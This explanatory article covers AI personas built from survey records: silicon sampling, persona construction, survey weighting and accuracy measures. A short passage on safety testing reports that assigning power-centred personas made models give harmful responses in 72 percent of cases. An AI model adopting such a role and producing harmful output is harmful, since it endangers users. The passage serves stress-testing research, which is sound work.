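# AI Personas Built from Population Survey Data

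## What survey personas are and what they are used for

A survey persona is a short description of a person that researchers write from a survey respondent's record. They give it to a language model, which then acts out that person or answers questions as them. For example, researchers might turn a record of a woman's age, religion, party and views on gun control into a short text, add a question, and use the model's reply in place of hers or those of people like her. Political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University presented the method in 2022 as a cheap aid to opinion research. Companies have since adopted it for market research, and people who test AI systems for safety use personas to simulate many kinds of users.

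### How a large survey works

A survey uses the answers of a small part of a population to describe the whole. Keeter says in *Polling course overview*, a set of lessons from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, that how pollsters choose that part matters more for accuracy than anything else. Careful pollsters use probability sampling, which gives everybody an equal, or at least a known, chance of selection. In the United States they often draw random telephone numbers, or random addresses from the Postal Service's list. They ask everyone they reach the same questions in the same words, usually with a fixed list of answers to choose from.

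Four surveys are common in work on personas. The General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, interviews US adults for about 90 minutes on their background, attitudes and behaviour. The World Values Survey has asked about social, political and religious values since 1981 in more than 120 countries, which hold almost 90 percent of the world's population according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. The American National Election Studies (ANES), which date from 1948, interview US adults before and after presidential elections, according to ICPSR's *American National Election Study (ANES) Series*. The American Trends Panel is a group of roughly 10,000 randomly selected US adults who take repeated surveys, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*.

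The public usually sees the marginal distribution of a question in such surveys, which is the share of people giving each answer. These shares are calculated from the microdata, a file with one row per respondent and one column per question. The GSS file for 1972 to 2024 has 75,699 rows. It stores answers as codes under short labels such as ABANY (a question on abortion), and a codebook gives the exact wording. Many rows have gaps. Since 1988 the GSS has put many of its core questions to a random two-thirds of each sample, and it asks only married people about happiness in marriage. Building a persona requires the microdata because only they show which answers occur together in the same person.

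No sample matches its population exactly. In a June 2026 wave of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, 3,488 of the 4,069 people Pew approached took part, a response rate of 86 percent. The cumulative response rate, which also counts people who declined to join the panel or later left it, was 3 percent, according to Pew's *Methodology* (2026). People who answer polls differ from those who do not. For example, college graduates take part more often.

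Pollsters correct for this with survey weights, which set how much each respondent counts. If graduates make up half of a sample but only 40 percent of the population, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.2, which gives the weighted sample the right mix. In practice, statisticians adjust for many characteristics at once. *Post-stratification Weights for GSS 1972-2022* (Wells, Seeskin and Ihde, 2024) computes weights that bring the GSS into line with Census Bureau totals for education, sex, marital status, age, region, race and other characteristics. The weights match each characteristic separately, so they do not guarantee the right number of, for example, divorced graduates in the rural South. Anyone who draws rows from the file without using the weights will get too many personas based on people who like answering surveys.

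Weights cannot correct for groups that a survey leaves out or for false answers. The GSS covers adults living in households, so it has no rows for people in prisons and nursing homes. Market researchers often rely on opt-in samples, where people volunteer online for small rewards. Some of those people lie about who they are, and a persona built from their answers would not describe a real person. When Pew asked one such sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12 percent of adults under 30 and 24 percent of those claiming to be Hispanic said yes.

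### How a profile changes a model's answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young, 2022) gives an example. After "Can you come", a model may rate "home" as more likely than "bananas", but after "Can you eat", the ranking reverses. Supplying text to shift the probabilities in this way is called conditioning.

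A persona conditions the model through a profile placed at the start of the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues, 2024) describes one persona as Linda, a fairly active 77-year-old with heart failure and rheumatoid arthritis who lives in the countryside. Other researchers add an explicit instruction. The prompt in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes the line "Respond authentically as this person would in real life, not as an AI."

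Survey personas might work because a model's training text came from a great many people, and what people write varies with who they are. People who call themselves strong Republicans, for example, tend to go on to express opinions common among strong Republicans. A model that predicts such text well must have learned, to some degree, which opinions go with which self-descriptions. The same reasoning suggests that personas might work less well for people who write little online, because they leave few patterns to learn. Much of the text about any group also comes from outsiders, so a model may reproduce the group's reputation instead of its opinions.

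### The first silicon samples

When Argyle and colleagues wrote, most discussion of bias in language models assumed that each model had a single overall slant. They argued that GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, contained many slants, and that the right profile could call up the one belonging to a particular group. They named the property *algorithmic fidelity*: how closely a conditioned model reproduces the answers, and the relations between answers, of the group it simulates. They proposed four criteria for it:

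- Social Science Turing Test: people cannot tell the model's responses from human ones.
- Backward Continuity: people reading a response can infer key facts about the profile behind it.
- Forward Continuity: the response follows naturally from the profile in form, tone and content.
- Pattern Correspondence: ideas, demographics and behaviour relate to one another as they do in human data.

They set no pass mark for any of these. What they asked for was repeated support across several data sources, measures and groups.

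Fidelity alone does not produce a correct poll, because the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of any country. The remedy they proposed was *silicon sampling*, in which a language model, conditioned on many personas in turn, takes the place of a human sample. Write V for a vote and B for a background. The overall vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

summed over all backgrounds. The model supplies the first factor, how people of a given background vote. A representative survey supplies the second, how common each background is. Suppose a model puts the Republican share at 30 percent among the young and 60 percent among the old. If four-fifths of its training text came from the young, the implied total is 36 percent; in a population split evenly between young and old it is 45 percent. Silicon sampling fixes the mix of backgrounds. It does nothing for a model that has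 the 30 or the 60 wrong.

In one of three studies, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the profiles of people who had each listed four words describing Democrats and Republicans, and had it write its own lists. They then hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought humans had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly more often from human lists (60.1 percent) than from GPT-3's (52.8 percent), though both rates were well above the one in three expected by chance.

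In the best-known study, on voting, researchers built profiles from up to ten ANES answers, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party, and recorded the probability GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name. The simulated Republican share was 39.1 percent for 2012, against 40.4 percent among the human respondents. The figures were 43.2 and 47.7 percent for 2016, and 47.2 and 41.2 percent for 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training data ended. The simulated vote matched the respondent's reported vote in 85 to 89 percent of cases.

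That agreement should be interpreted cautiously because the profiles already included party and ideology, which together predict most American votes. The match was 97 percent among strong partisans in all three years, but only 53 percent among pure independents in 2020, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues fairly point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, but independents are also the group for whom a persona would have had to add information beyond the party label.

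In the last study, which was harder, GPT-3 received eleven of a respondent's answers from the 2016 ANES and had to produce the twelfth. The team measured how strongly each pair of items was associated using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. On average, the simulated and human values differed by only 0.026. The team was testing groups and said they did not expect the model to reproduce individuals.

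Personas that work for US politics do not necessarily work for other subjects. Amirova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play heart-failure patients in interviews about exercise, with each simulated patient matched to a real interviewee. The main themes resembled those of the real interviews, but structure and tone differed strikingly, and the team judged the model's fidelity too low for the purpose. They concluded that researchers have to check fidelity afresh for each question and population.

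### Whose opinions a model gives by default

Argyle and colleagues had studied how a model answers when given a profile. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) also tested models without one. It introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American Trends Panel surveys, and used it to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

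For each question, they compare the probability the model gave to each answer with the weighted human distribution. Their score accounts for the order of the answers. Suppose every human picks the first answer on a four-point scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that always picks the second answer is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, while a model that always picks the last scores 0. They average these scores over questions to get an overall score between 0 and 1.

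Each of the 60 groups had opinions closer to the general public's than any model did. For most models, the gap was about as wide as that between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained only to predict internet text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, even though members of real groups disagree with one another.

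Santurkar and colleagues then added a description of a group to the prompt, for 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved closer to the group's, but only modestly, and none of the gaps between well-matched and badly matched groups disappeared, even though the team tried three wordings per question and kept the best. This result fits poorly with the 2022 findings, but OpinionQA's prompts named one group at a time, while Argyle and colleagues supplied a fuller profile. The models in both papers are now several generations old, but *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) still used OpinionQA's questions, along with the GSS, as test data.

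### Present uses

Opinion research remains the most direct use. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) applies the method to a nationally representative survey of Singaporeans and lists psychology, behavioural economics and market research among the other fields trying it. Pollsters disagree about whether it belongs in polling. Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work* that Pew does not use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion.

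Businesses have fewer reservations about survey personas. Simile, a start-up that sells "agentic twins" for companies to survey in place of real customers, raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. The economist John Horton argues for such products in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*. He says market research is essentially a prediction problem, so firms should consider simulating the effects of a decision before making it. AI developers also use personas to generate training data, because a model produces more varied text when it writes from the perspectives of many different people.

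Safety testers use personas in two ways. A *simulated user* is a model given a persona to play the human in a conversation with the AI system being tested. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used five high-risk characters, including people with eating disorders and members of the incel community, to see how AI companion apps would respond. An *assigned role* is a persona that the system being tested is told to adopt. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) gave models personas built around particular values. Those centred on power produced harmful responses in 72 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for those centred on universalism, a concern for all people.

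The same profile can test for different failures, depending on whether it describes a simulated user or a role assigned to the system. A simulated user tests whether the system treats a vulnerable or hostile person badly, so the test is only as good as the imitation of that person, and it matters how many such people there are. An assigned role tests whether the profile changes the system's own conduct. Even an unrealistic role can expose a real weakness, but how often that weakness comes up depends on which roles developers and users assign, which no population survey records. A set of simulated users also does not amount to a survey. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a benchmark for user simulation, describes its personas as diagnostic instruments and rules out reading them as probability samples of real populations.

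How far anyone should rely on survey personas depends on four questions. The first is whether the simulation matches the people it represents. Pew researchers Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The second is how the practice affects the respondents, who agreed to answer a questionnaire. The third is how common risky traits are and in whom they cluster. Risky traits are dispositions and conditions that raise the chance of harm to others or to the person who has them. The fourth is whom a safety test should simulate, since the people most likely to suffer or cause harm may be so rare that a representative sample of the population contains hardly any of them.

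## From a survey record to a persona

Researchers go from a row in a survey file to a simulated poll result in six steps. They choose which columns to use, decide what to do about missing answers, turn the codes into text, ask the model a question, read its answer, and combine the answers of many personas into an estimate for the population. Each step has several reasonable options, and the choice can change the result.

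An invented respondent will serve as an example. Her row in the file looks like this:

| Column | Stored value | Meaning in the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| AGE | 58 | 58 years old |
| SEX | 2 | Female |
| REGION | 3 | Midwest |
| MARITAL | 3 | Divorced |
| DEGREE | 1 | High school |
| JOB | 3602 | Home care aide |
| INCOME | -98 | Refused to answer |
| RELIGION | 1 | Protestant |
| GOD | 10 | God is very important in her life (10 out of 10) |
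| AUTHORITY | 1 | More respect for authority would be a good thing |
| TRUST | 2 | One can't be too careful with people |
| PETITION | 1 | Has signed a petition |
| COURTS | 2 | Courts are not harsh enough with criminals |
| GUN | 1 | There is a gun in her home |
| HEALTH | 1 | Government spends too little on health |
| WEIGHT | 1.5 | Counts as one and a half people |

Suppose researchers want to know what share of adults think people should need a police permit to buy a gun. If the survey never asked one of its respondents that question, a model has to answer it for her.

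### Choosing the variables

Survey files contain far more variables than anyone would put in a prompt. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of picking five attributes for each persona. It uses the GSS, its German counterpart, and the US and German parts of the World Values Survey, which each have 207 to 582 variables. Six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered 20 held-out questions per survey. Respondents largely agreed on half of these and were divided on the rest.

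For questions whose answers have no natural order, the team measured disagreement with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where p is the share of people giving each answer and n is the number of possible answers. H is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers split evenly. A yes-or-no question with a 95 to 5 split scores 0.29.

The best method, and one of the simplest, was to take the five variables that correlate most strongly with the target question in the survey data. Letting the models choose the variables worked less well, although the team had expected it to work better because the models might be able to identify which details affect their answers. The models' choices were also unstable. When the team repeated the request with the variables in a new order, the smallest models chose even their most common variable in only about 15 percent of runs, compared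 with about 57 percent for the largest Llama model.

On average, prompts with a persona produced answers closer to the human ones than prompts without a persona, whichever selection method the team used. Personas helped most on divisive questions. When nearly everyone agrees, a model's default answer often already matches the majority's, and the persona's details can push the model away from a correct answer.

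Selecting attributes by correlation requires human answers to the target question or a very similar one, and a company asking about a product that does not exist yet has neither. The team also did not test five randomly chosen attributes, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from relevant information and how much from the variety that any set of personas brings.

A persona may need more than demographics. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, eight demographic attributes of each US respondent to the World Values Survey, then asked 31 of the survey's questions. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, they found no clear overall improvement over asking without a persona, and the answers for some under-represented groups got worse. Both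 models are weak by present standards, so current models may do better with the same attributes.

Values and attitudes give a model more information about a person, but the model may rely on them too heavily. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey. They estimated how much each attribute contributed to the part of an answer that the whole profile could predict. Personal values accounted for roughly a third of that part among the human respondents, more than half for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about seven tenths for GPT-5-mini.

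### Handling missing answers

The woman in the example refused to state her income. Taday Morocho and colleagues left out any attribute a respondent had not given, so they would leave income out of her persona. Leaving it out adds nothing false, but the model may still infer an income from her job. Keeping the survey's own label, "Refused to answer", would stay closer to the record, but a model might infer something from the refusal.

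Researchers could also impute her income, or estimate it from the incomes of similar respondents. The persona would then be complete, but nothing in it would distinguish the estimated income from the facts she reported.

Another way to deal with missing answers is to choose respondents who skipped few questions. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) groups people by age, gender and household stage, then ranks each group's members by how many questions they answered. This keeps the demographic mix but favours diligent respondents, who may differ in other ways from people of the same age and gender who skip questions.

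### Turning codes into text

Many survey codebooks are still PDF files, so Fröhling and colleagues had to write software to extract the questions and answer options. They then had GPT-5.1 shorten each question into a phrase that makes sense on its own, and checked the results by hand.

Numbers raise a different problem, because a model may lack the context to interpret 2.3 on some scale as high or low. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadians would judge their country's AI strategy, uses records from PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills. The simulation gives exact years of education but converts scores on traits such as openness to "lower", "typical" or "higher", with cut-offs at the 25th and 75th percentiles. These labels are easy to interpret, but they make the middle half of the population identical on each trait.

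A sentence based on a survey answer can suggest more than the answer itself does. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) had a model write one sentence for every possible answer to a question. In one version, the sentence only had to convey the answer. In two others, it also had to discourage conclusions that the answer did not justify. For example, someone who opposes homosexuality need not hold conservative views on everything, and someone who voted need not care much about politics. Personas with sentences from the latter two versions predicted survey results more accurately. It made no significant difference whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them.

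Hedges also need careful wording, because some attribute a new opinion to the respondent. "You are moderate on other issues" does this, whereas "This does not settle your other views" only blocks an inference.

### One record, four personas

The simplest persona for the woman in the example uses her demographics:

> You are a 58-year-old divorced woman living in the Midwest. You finished high school and work as a home care aide. You are a Protestant.

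Nearly every survey records such facts, so researchers can build the same kind of persona almost anywhere and match it to census totals. But the model has to guess all her opinions. For example, it can guess her view on gun permits only from what it has learned about women, Midwesterners, Protestants and other groups she belongs to.

A value persona describes broad convictions instead:

> God is very important in your life, though this alone does not determine your political views. You would welcome more respect for authority. You believe you can't be too careful with people. You have signed a petition, but you don't necessarily follow politics closely.

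The model now has some of her actual outlook and doesn't have to infer it from her background, but it has no information on how she applies it. Respect for authority might make her favour police permits, while distrust of other people might make her want a gun without delay.

An answer-history persona lists her earlier answers, preferably those closest to the new question:

> Are the courts too harsh or not harsh enough with criminals? Not harsh enough. Is there a gun in your home? Yes. Does the government spend too much or too little on health? Too little.

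The gun in her home is probably the most useful fact in the record for predicting her view on gun permits. The model still has to estimate how much it matters, since many gun owners support permits. Researchers can expand the record to hundreds of answers or replace it with a long interview, but more detail also makes the respondent easier to identify.

Finally, a model can turn the record into a narrative backstory:

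> You grew up in a small Ohio town where nobody locked their doors. You have lived alone since your divorce, and you keep your father's old revolver in the bedside drawer. You find some peace in church after long shifts caring for elderly people. You worry that the courts let dangerous people go.

The story connects facts that were separate columns in the file, and it reads like the kind of text models learn from. But the respondent never mentioned Ohio, unlocked doors, living alone or her father's revolver. If the writer model had given her a family of deer hunters instead, the answering model might well have produced an answer more strongly opposed to permits. Part of the guessing now happens when the persona is written, where it is harder to notice than in the answer.

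Abels and colleagues compared several of these options on 35 questions from the World Values Survey, using twelve models and ten places, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and the United Kingdom. Their value personas drew on ten other questions from the survey, which political scientists use to map cultures by their attitudes to matters such as religion, authority and self-expression. For most pairs of model and country, these personas predicted the average answer better than demographic personas or a simple instruction to answer as someone from that country. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Describing the values in sentences also worked better than showing the model the original questions and answers as examples.

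Some of the 35 test questions are similar to the material in the personas. One asks how important religion is, and several ask about confidence in authorities. A value persona might help less with a question about a brand of yoghurt. The team measured only national averages and says its results do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

The evidence for backstories is weaker than their vividness suggests. *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) turned 232 of a person's World Values Survey answers into a story and used it to predict that person's other answers. With DeepSeek-V3, the average error was 0.257 using the story, 0.304 using only the three most relevant answers, 0.355 using a list of all 232, and 0.507 for random guessing.

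However, ValueSim also has the model consider the person's thoughts, feelings and habits in separate prompts, and then merges the three predictions. When the team kept those prompts but replaced the story with the original answers, DeepSeek-V3's error rose only from 0.244 to 0.256, while its share of exactly correct answers rose slightly, from 51.1 to 51.9 percent. The story made a bigger difference for the older GPT-3.5, whose error rose from 0.264 to 0.304 without it. Du and colleagues tested only 100 respondents and warn that a backstory may distort or invent parts of someone's life. They also found that most of the benefit came from the first hundred or so answers.

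### Putting the question and reading the answer

Abels and colleagues put the persona and an instruction to adopt it in the system message, the part of the prompt that sets up a model's role. The question and its numbered answers follow. The researchers tried more than a dozen versions of the instruction and found only modest differences. The best one told the model it was taking part in a social science simulation.

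Rewording a persona prompt can change how the persona affects a model's answers. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk, shifted the answers of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they reworded the prompt, the old measurements predicted the new answers less well than fresh measurements did in all six models in this test. Changing only the prompt's worked examples, or the country it named, often reduced predictive accuracy less. Anyone who validates a set of personas and then rewrites the prompt or changes the model should therefore validate them again.

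Researchers can read the model's answer in several ways. Taday Morocho and colleagues took one sampled reply for each persona and question, as an interviewer would. They set the temperature, which controls how varied a model's replies are, to 0.3. A temperature of T makes each option's probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at a temperature of 1. If "favour" has a probability of 60 percent at a temperature of 1, that probability rises to 79 percent at 0.3 and 100 percent at 0.

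The second approach is to read the model's probabilities for the options directly, as Argyle and colleagues did with GPT-3. This captures the 60 percent without any sampling, but some companies do not show users their models' probabilities. Abels and colleagues used this method and found that lowering the temperature below 1 made their population estimates worse.

One can also ask the model to state a percentage for each answer, such as 30 percent for one and 70 percent for another. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* reports that this reproduced the opinions of demographic groups better than having each persona choose one answer and counting the choices. When personas chose one answer, they tended to choose the most popular one, and many other options received no votes. Stated percentages suit a group estimate, but a persona that gives them is making a forecast instead of choosing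 an answer as a real respondent would.

### From personas to a population estimate

To estimate how many people in the population would give answer r to question q, researchers average over the personas and let each count according to its survey weight:

estimated share for r = Σ wᵢ × p(r | q, πᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Here πᵢ is the i-th persona, wᵢ is its weight, and p(r | q, πᵢ) is the probability that the model gives answer r to question q when it has that persona.

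Take three personas with weights of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and suppose that the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 of agreeing that gun buyers should need a permit. The woman in the example is the third. The estimate is

(0.5 × 0.9 + 1.0 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 1.15 / 3 = 38 percent.

Without the weights, the estimate would be (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3, or 50 percent. The two estimates differ by twelve points only because the sample over-represents people like the first persona and under-represents people like the third.

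The estimate also depends on how answers are read from the personas. If each persona gave its more likely answer, only the first would agree, and the weighted estimate would fall to 0.5 / 3, or 17 percent. Sampling replies would give an average estimate of 38 percent over many runs, but the estimate from a single run with three personas could be far from that.

Researchers can also apply the weights earlier, when they choose the records. *Conditional Endorsement* draws 3,200 records from the skills survey, and records with larger weights are more likely to be drawn. A plain average over such a sample is representative. Weighting it again would count the weights twice, which in the example above would give about 31 percent. Others apply the weights at the end, as *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) does when it scores simulated answers against the real distribution.

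Some studies have good reasons to leave weights out. Suchecki and Florès took exactly 500 people from each of 28 countries because they wanted to know how personas shape answers, and every country was equally useful for that. Germany and Iceland therefore count equally in their averages, despite Germany's far larger population, so the averages do not describe Europe as a whole.

Even a well-weighted set of personas tends to agree with itself too much. Abels and colleagues found that their simulated answers varied much less than human ones, and they developed a correction. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out, but on an ordered scale it also drags the average towards the middle. They therefore add a second factor that pulls the average back:

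new probability of option k ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ),

where rₖ is the option's position on the scale and β is whatever number restores the original average.

For example, suppose a model gives probabilities of 4, 90, 5 and 1 percent to the four answers from "strongly agree" (1) to "strongly disagree" (4), for an average of 2.03. A temperature of 2 changes them to about 14, 64, 15 and 7 percent and raises the average to 2.15. Adding the second factor changes them to 18, 66, 12 and 4 percent and brings the average back to 2.03.

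The team chose the temperature for each question by fitting it to human answers on all the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones. But the method deliberately keeps the model's average, so it cannot correct an average that is wrong. It also needs some human data to set the temperature.

### Personas from other sources of data

Companies often have detailed records about people who have never taken the survey they want to simulate. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* tests whether such records can replace survey answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote personas from film reviews, Amazon shopping histories and several surveys, and inferred each person's age, sex, party and other characteristics. To simulate a group, such as Democrats, the researchers used the 30 personas that the model had most confidently placed in it.

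They scored the results by total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. On GSS questions, telling the model only one fact about the group, such as "You are Male", gave a distance of 0.151. Personas from shopping histories scored 0.163, those from film reviews 0.169, and those from other surveys between 0.167 and 0.192. Some of the personas from other surveys therefore did worse than a prompt with no information about the group, which scored 0.169.

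The main problem was that the personas described the wrong people. Film reviewers are not a representative sample of Americans, and a model that mistakes a woman's purchases for a man's will use her persona to simulate men. When the team sorted personas by people's true demographics, the distance for personas from one Pew survey fell substantially, from 0.184 to 0.159, but this was still no better than the single fact. Correctly sorted personas did better than the single fact in some cases. On a survey about inequality, those from the same Pew survey scored 0.188, against 0.204 for the single fact.

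Personas did better when they came from the target survey itself. Personas built from 80 percent of the GSS questions and each person's true demographics predicted the remaining answers with an average distance of 0.134, compared with 0.149 for the single fact. They were more accurate in all three random splits of the questions, though by varying amounts. With only 20 percent of the questions, they had no advantage.

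These results are a reason for caution about detailed customer profiles. Someone's film reviews may be much longer than her census form and still reveal less about her views on gun permits. A company that wants to use such data should first check whether its customers resemble the people it hopes to simulate, and compare its personas with personas built from a one-line demographic prompt.

### Details that no respondent gave

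The details in the personas discussed so far mostly come from real people. It is cheaper to start with a few census facts and have a model invent the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what this does to a simulated population. They began with personas that contained only age, sex, race and state, which they drew from census data on how these characteristics occur together. They then had models add more in three ways:

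- Objective tables added facts such as income, education and occupation.
- Subjective tables added political views, personality scores, hobbies and habits as well.
- Descriptive personas were free-form life stories, written directly from the census facts.

The team generated about a million personas with six open models and used them to simulate the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. The personas built only from census data came closest to the real results. The more a model had added to the personas, the further left the simulated voters moved. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas' life stories and also answered for them, every state voted Democratic in 2024. The drift appeared in all three elections, although the models' training data probably included the results of the first two. It also appeared when one model answered for personas that another had written.

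The same shift showed up outside politics. Personas with more invented detail more often preferred an environmentally friendly car to one that cost $10,000 less, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The team had no human answers to these questions, so it could not tell which version of the personas was right.

The content of the personas suggests why. The life stories were more positive and emotional than the tables. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and contained little about hardship. A simulated population made up of people who volunteer and are proud of their heritage will probably not vote like the US population.

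A small calculation shows how this can ruin an estimate even when the model answers perfectly. Suppose that half of the people with a certain age, sex, race and state are Republicans, and that 90 percent of the Republicans and 10 percent of the others support a candidate. The candidate's true share is 50 percent. Now let a model write the personas and make only 20 percent of them Republican. Even if it predicts the vote of each persona correctly, the result is

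0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 percent.

Silicon sampling was meant to prevent this by taking the mix of backgrounds from a representative survey instead of from the model. Invented details reintroduce the model's own mix. Survey weights cannot correct for this because they only balance the characteristics that the statisticians recorded.

Detail is not harmful in itself, but its source matters. Du and colleagues got better predictions as they added more of a respondent's own answers, and personas built from the GSS improved in the same way. A persona that contains only what a respondent reported may be incomplete, but its combination of traits belongs to a real person. When a model fills in the rest, the persona shows how the model portrays such a person.

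Many personas fall somewhere in between. One persona in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* describes a man with only some confidence in the executive branch of government, and adds that this suggests "a degree of political skepticism". His level of confidence is a survey answer, while the skepticism is the model's interpretation, though a plausible one. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) goes further. One of its prompts instructs a model to turn a short description into a "richly detailed character" from Germany, with enough values and attitudes to answer the whole World Values Survey. The prompt requires every detail to be plausible, but a set of individually plausible personas can still include far too many cheerful, educated and liberal people.

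Researchers who need more than the census provides can often get it from survey data instead of having a model make it up. To give a persona a political party, for example, they can find survey respondents of the same age, sex, race and region, pick one at random in proportion to the survey weights, and copy that person's party. If a weighted half of those respondents are Republicans, about half of the personas with that profile will be too.

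## How well simulated samples match public opinion

A simulated poll is accurate if the share of personas giving each answer matches the share of the public who would give it. This can happen even when many individual personas are wrong, because wrong yes answers and wrong no answers cancel out. Pollsters, campaigns and market researchers mostly want these shares, both for the whole public and for groups such as Republicans or women over 65. Most tests therefore compare the simulated shares with results from a survey of real people or an election.

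### Measuring the error

The error of an estimate is the estimate minus the true figure. Pew Research Center (2023) gives the example of the 2020 presidential election, in which 47 percent of voters chose Donald Trump. An estimate of 42 percent would have an error of −5 points, and an estimate of 49 percent would have an error of +2.

Signed errors can cancel out and hide large mistakes. The simulated Republican shares that Argyle and colleagues got from GPT-3 differed from the human figures by −1.3 points for 2012, −4.5 for 2016 and +6.0 for 2020, which average to almost zero. Researchers usually drop the signs before averaging to get the mean absolute error, which here is (1.3 + 4.5 + 6.0) / 3, or 3.9 points.

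For a single question with K possible answers, two measures are common:

mean absolute error = (1/K) × Σ |sₖ − hₖ|

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |sₖ − hₖ|

where sₖ is the simulated share giving answer k and hₖ is the human share.

Suppose 60 percent of people answer yes and 40 percent answer no, while the simulation gives 70 and 30. Both shares are off by 10 points, so the mean absolute error is 10 points. The total variation distance is half the sum of the two errors, which is also 10 points. This means ten of every hundred simulated people would have to switch from yes to no to match the survey.

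The two measures agree when a question has two options but differ when it has more. If people split evenly over five answers and the simulation gives 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15 percent, the mean absolute error is only 8 points, although a fifth of the simulated people would have to change their answers to match the real split. A small mean absolute error is therefore weaker evidence of a good match on a question with many options.

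A simulation can also match overall public opinion while getting subgroups wrong. Suppose half the public is Republican, and 30 percent of Republicans and 70 percent of everyone else support a policy. A simulation that estimates 10 and 90 percent instead gets total support right, at 50 percent, but is off by 20 points for each group.

The human survey figures used as the standard also contain sampling error. With a simple random sample of 1,500 people, a share near 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.5 points. The margin is about 7 points for a subgroup of 180 people and about 22 points for a subgroup of 20. Some of the apparent error in simulated small groups therefore comes from the human survey.

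### Pew's 2026 experiment

Pew Research Center tested the method in September 2026. Smith and colleagues gave language models profile information about people, a setup they call digital twins, and compared the resulting synthetic surveys with high-quality polls. They examined topical questions separately, as well as factual knowledge and how certain the simulated people sounded. The results varied across the models they tested.

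*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents produced poor overall estimates and large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

A model that gives every persona its group's typical answer could produce both exaggerated differences between groups and near-universal answers within them. Suppose 65 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats oppose a law, a gap of 30 points. If every persona gave its party's typical answer, opposition would be 100 percent among Republicans and zero among Democrats, a gap of 100 points. With equal numbers in both parties, overall opposition would still be 50 percent, which is correct.

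These errors matter because political analysts often care more about divisions between groups than about the overall result. A campaign that relied on such a survey might wrongly treat a third of the other party's voters as unreachable, and a newspaper might report that Americans are far more polarised than they are.

Black adults make up a small part of most general samples, so human estimates for them are less precise and researchers have more reason to fill the gap with simulated respondents. Pew's results suggest that the simulation is least reliable for this group. The errors for Republicans, also among the largest, fit the liberal lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in some of OpenAI's models. Pew had also warned in May 2026 that earlier studies found synthetic respondents stereotyped groups, represented Republican views less well and understated disagreement.

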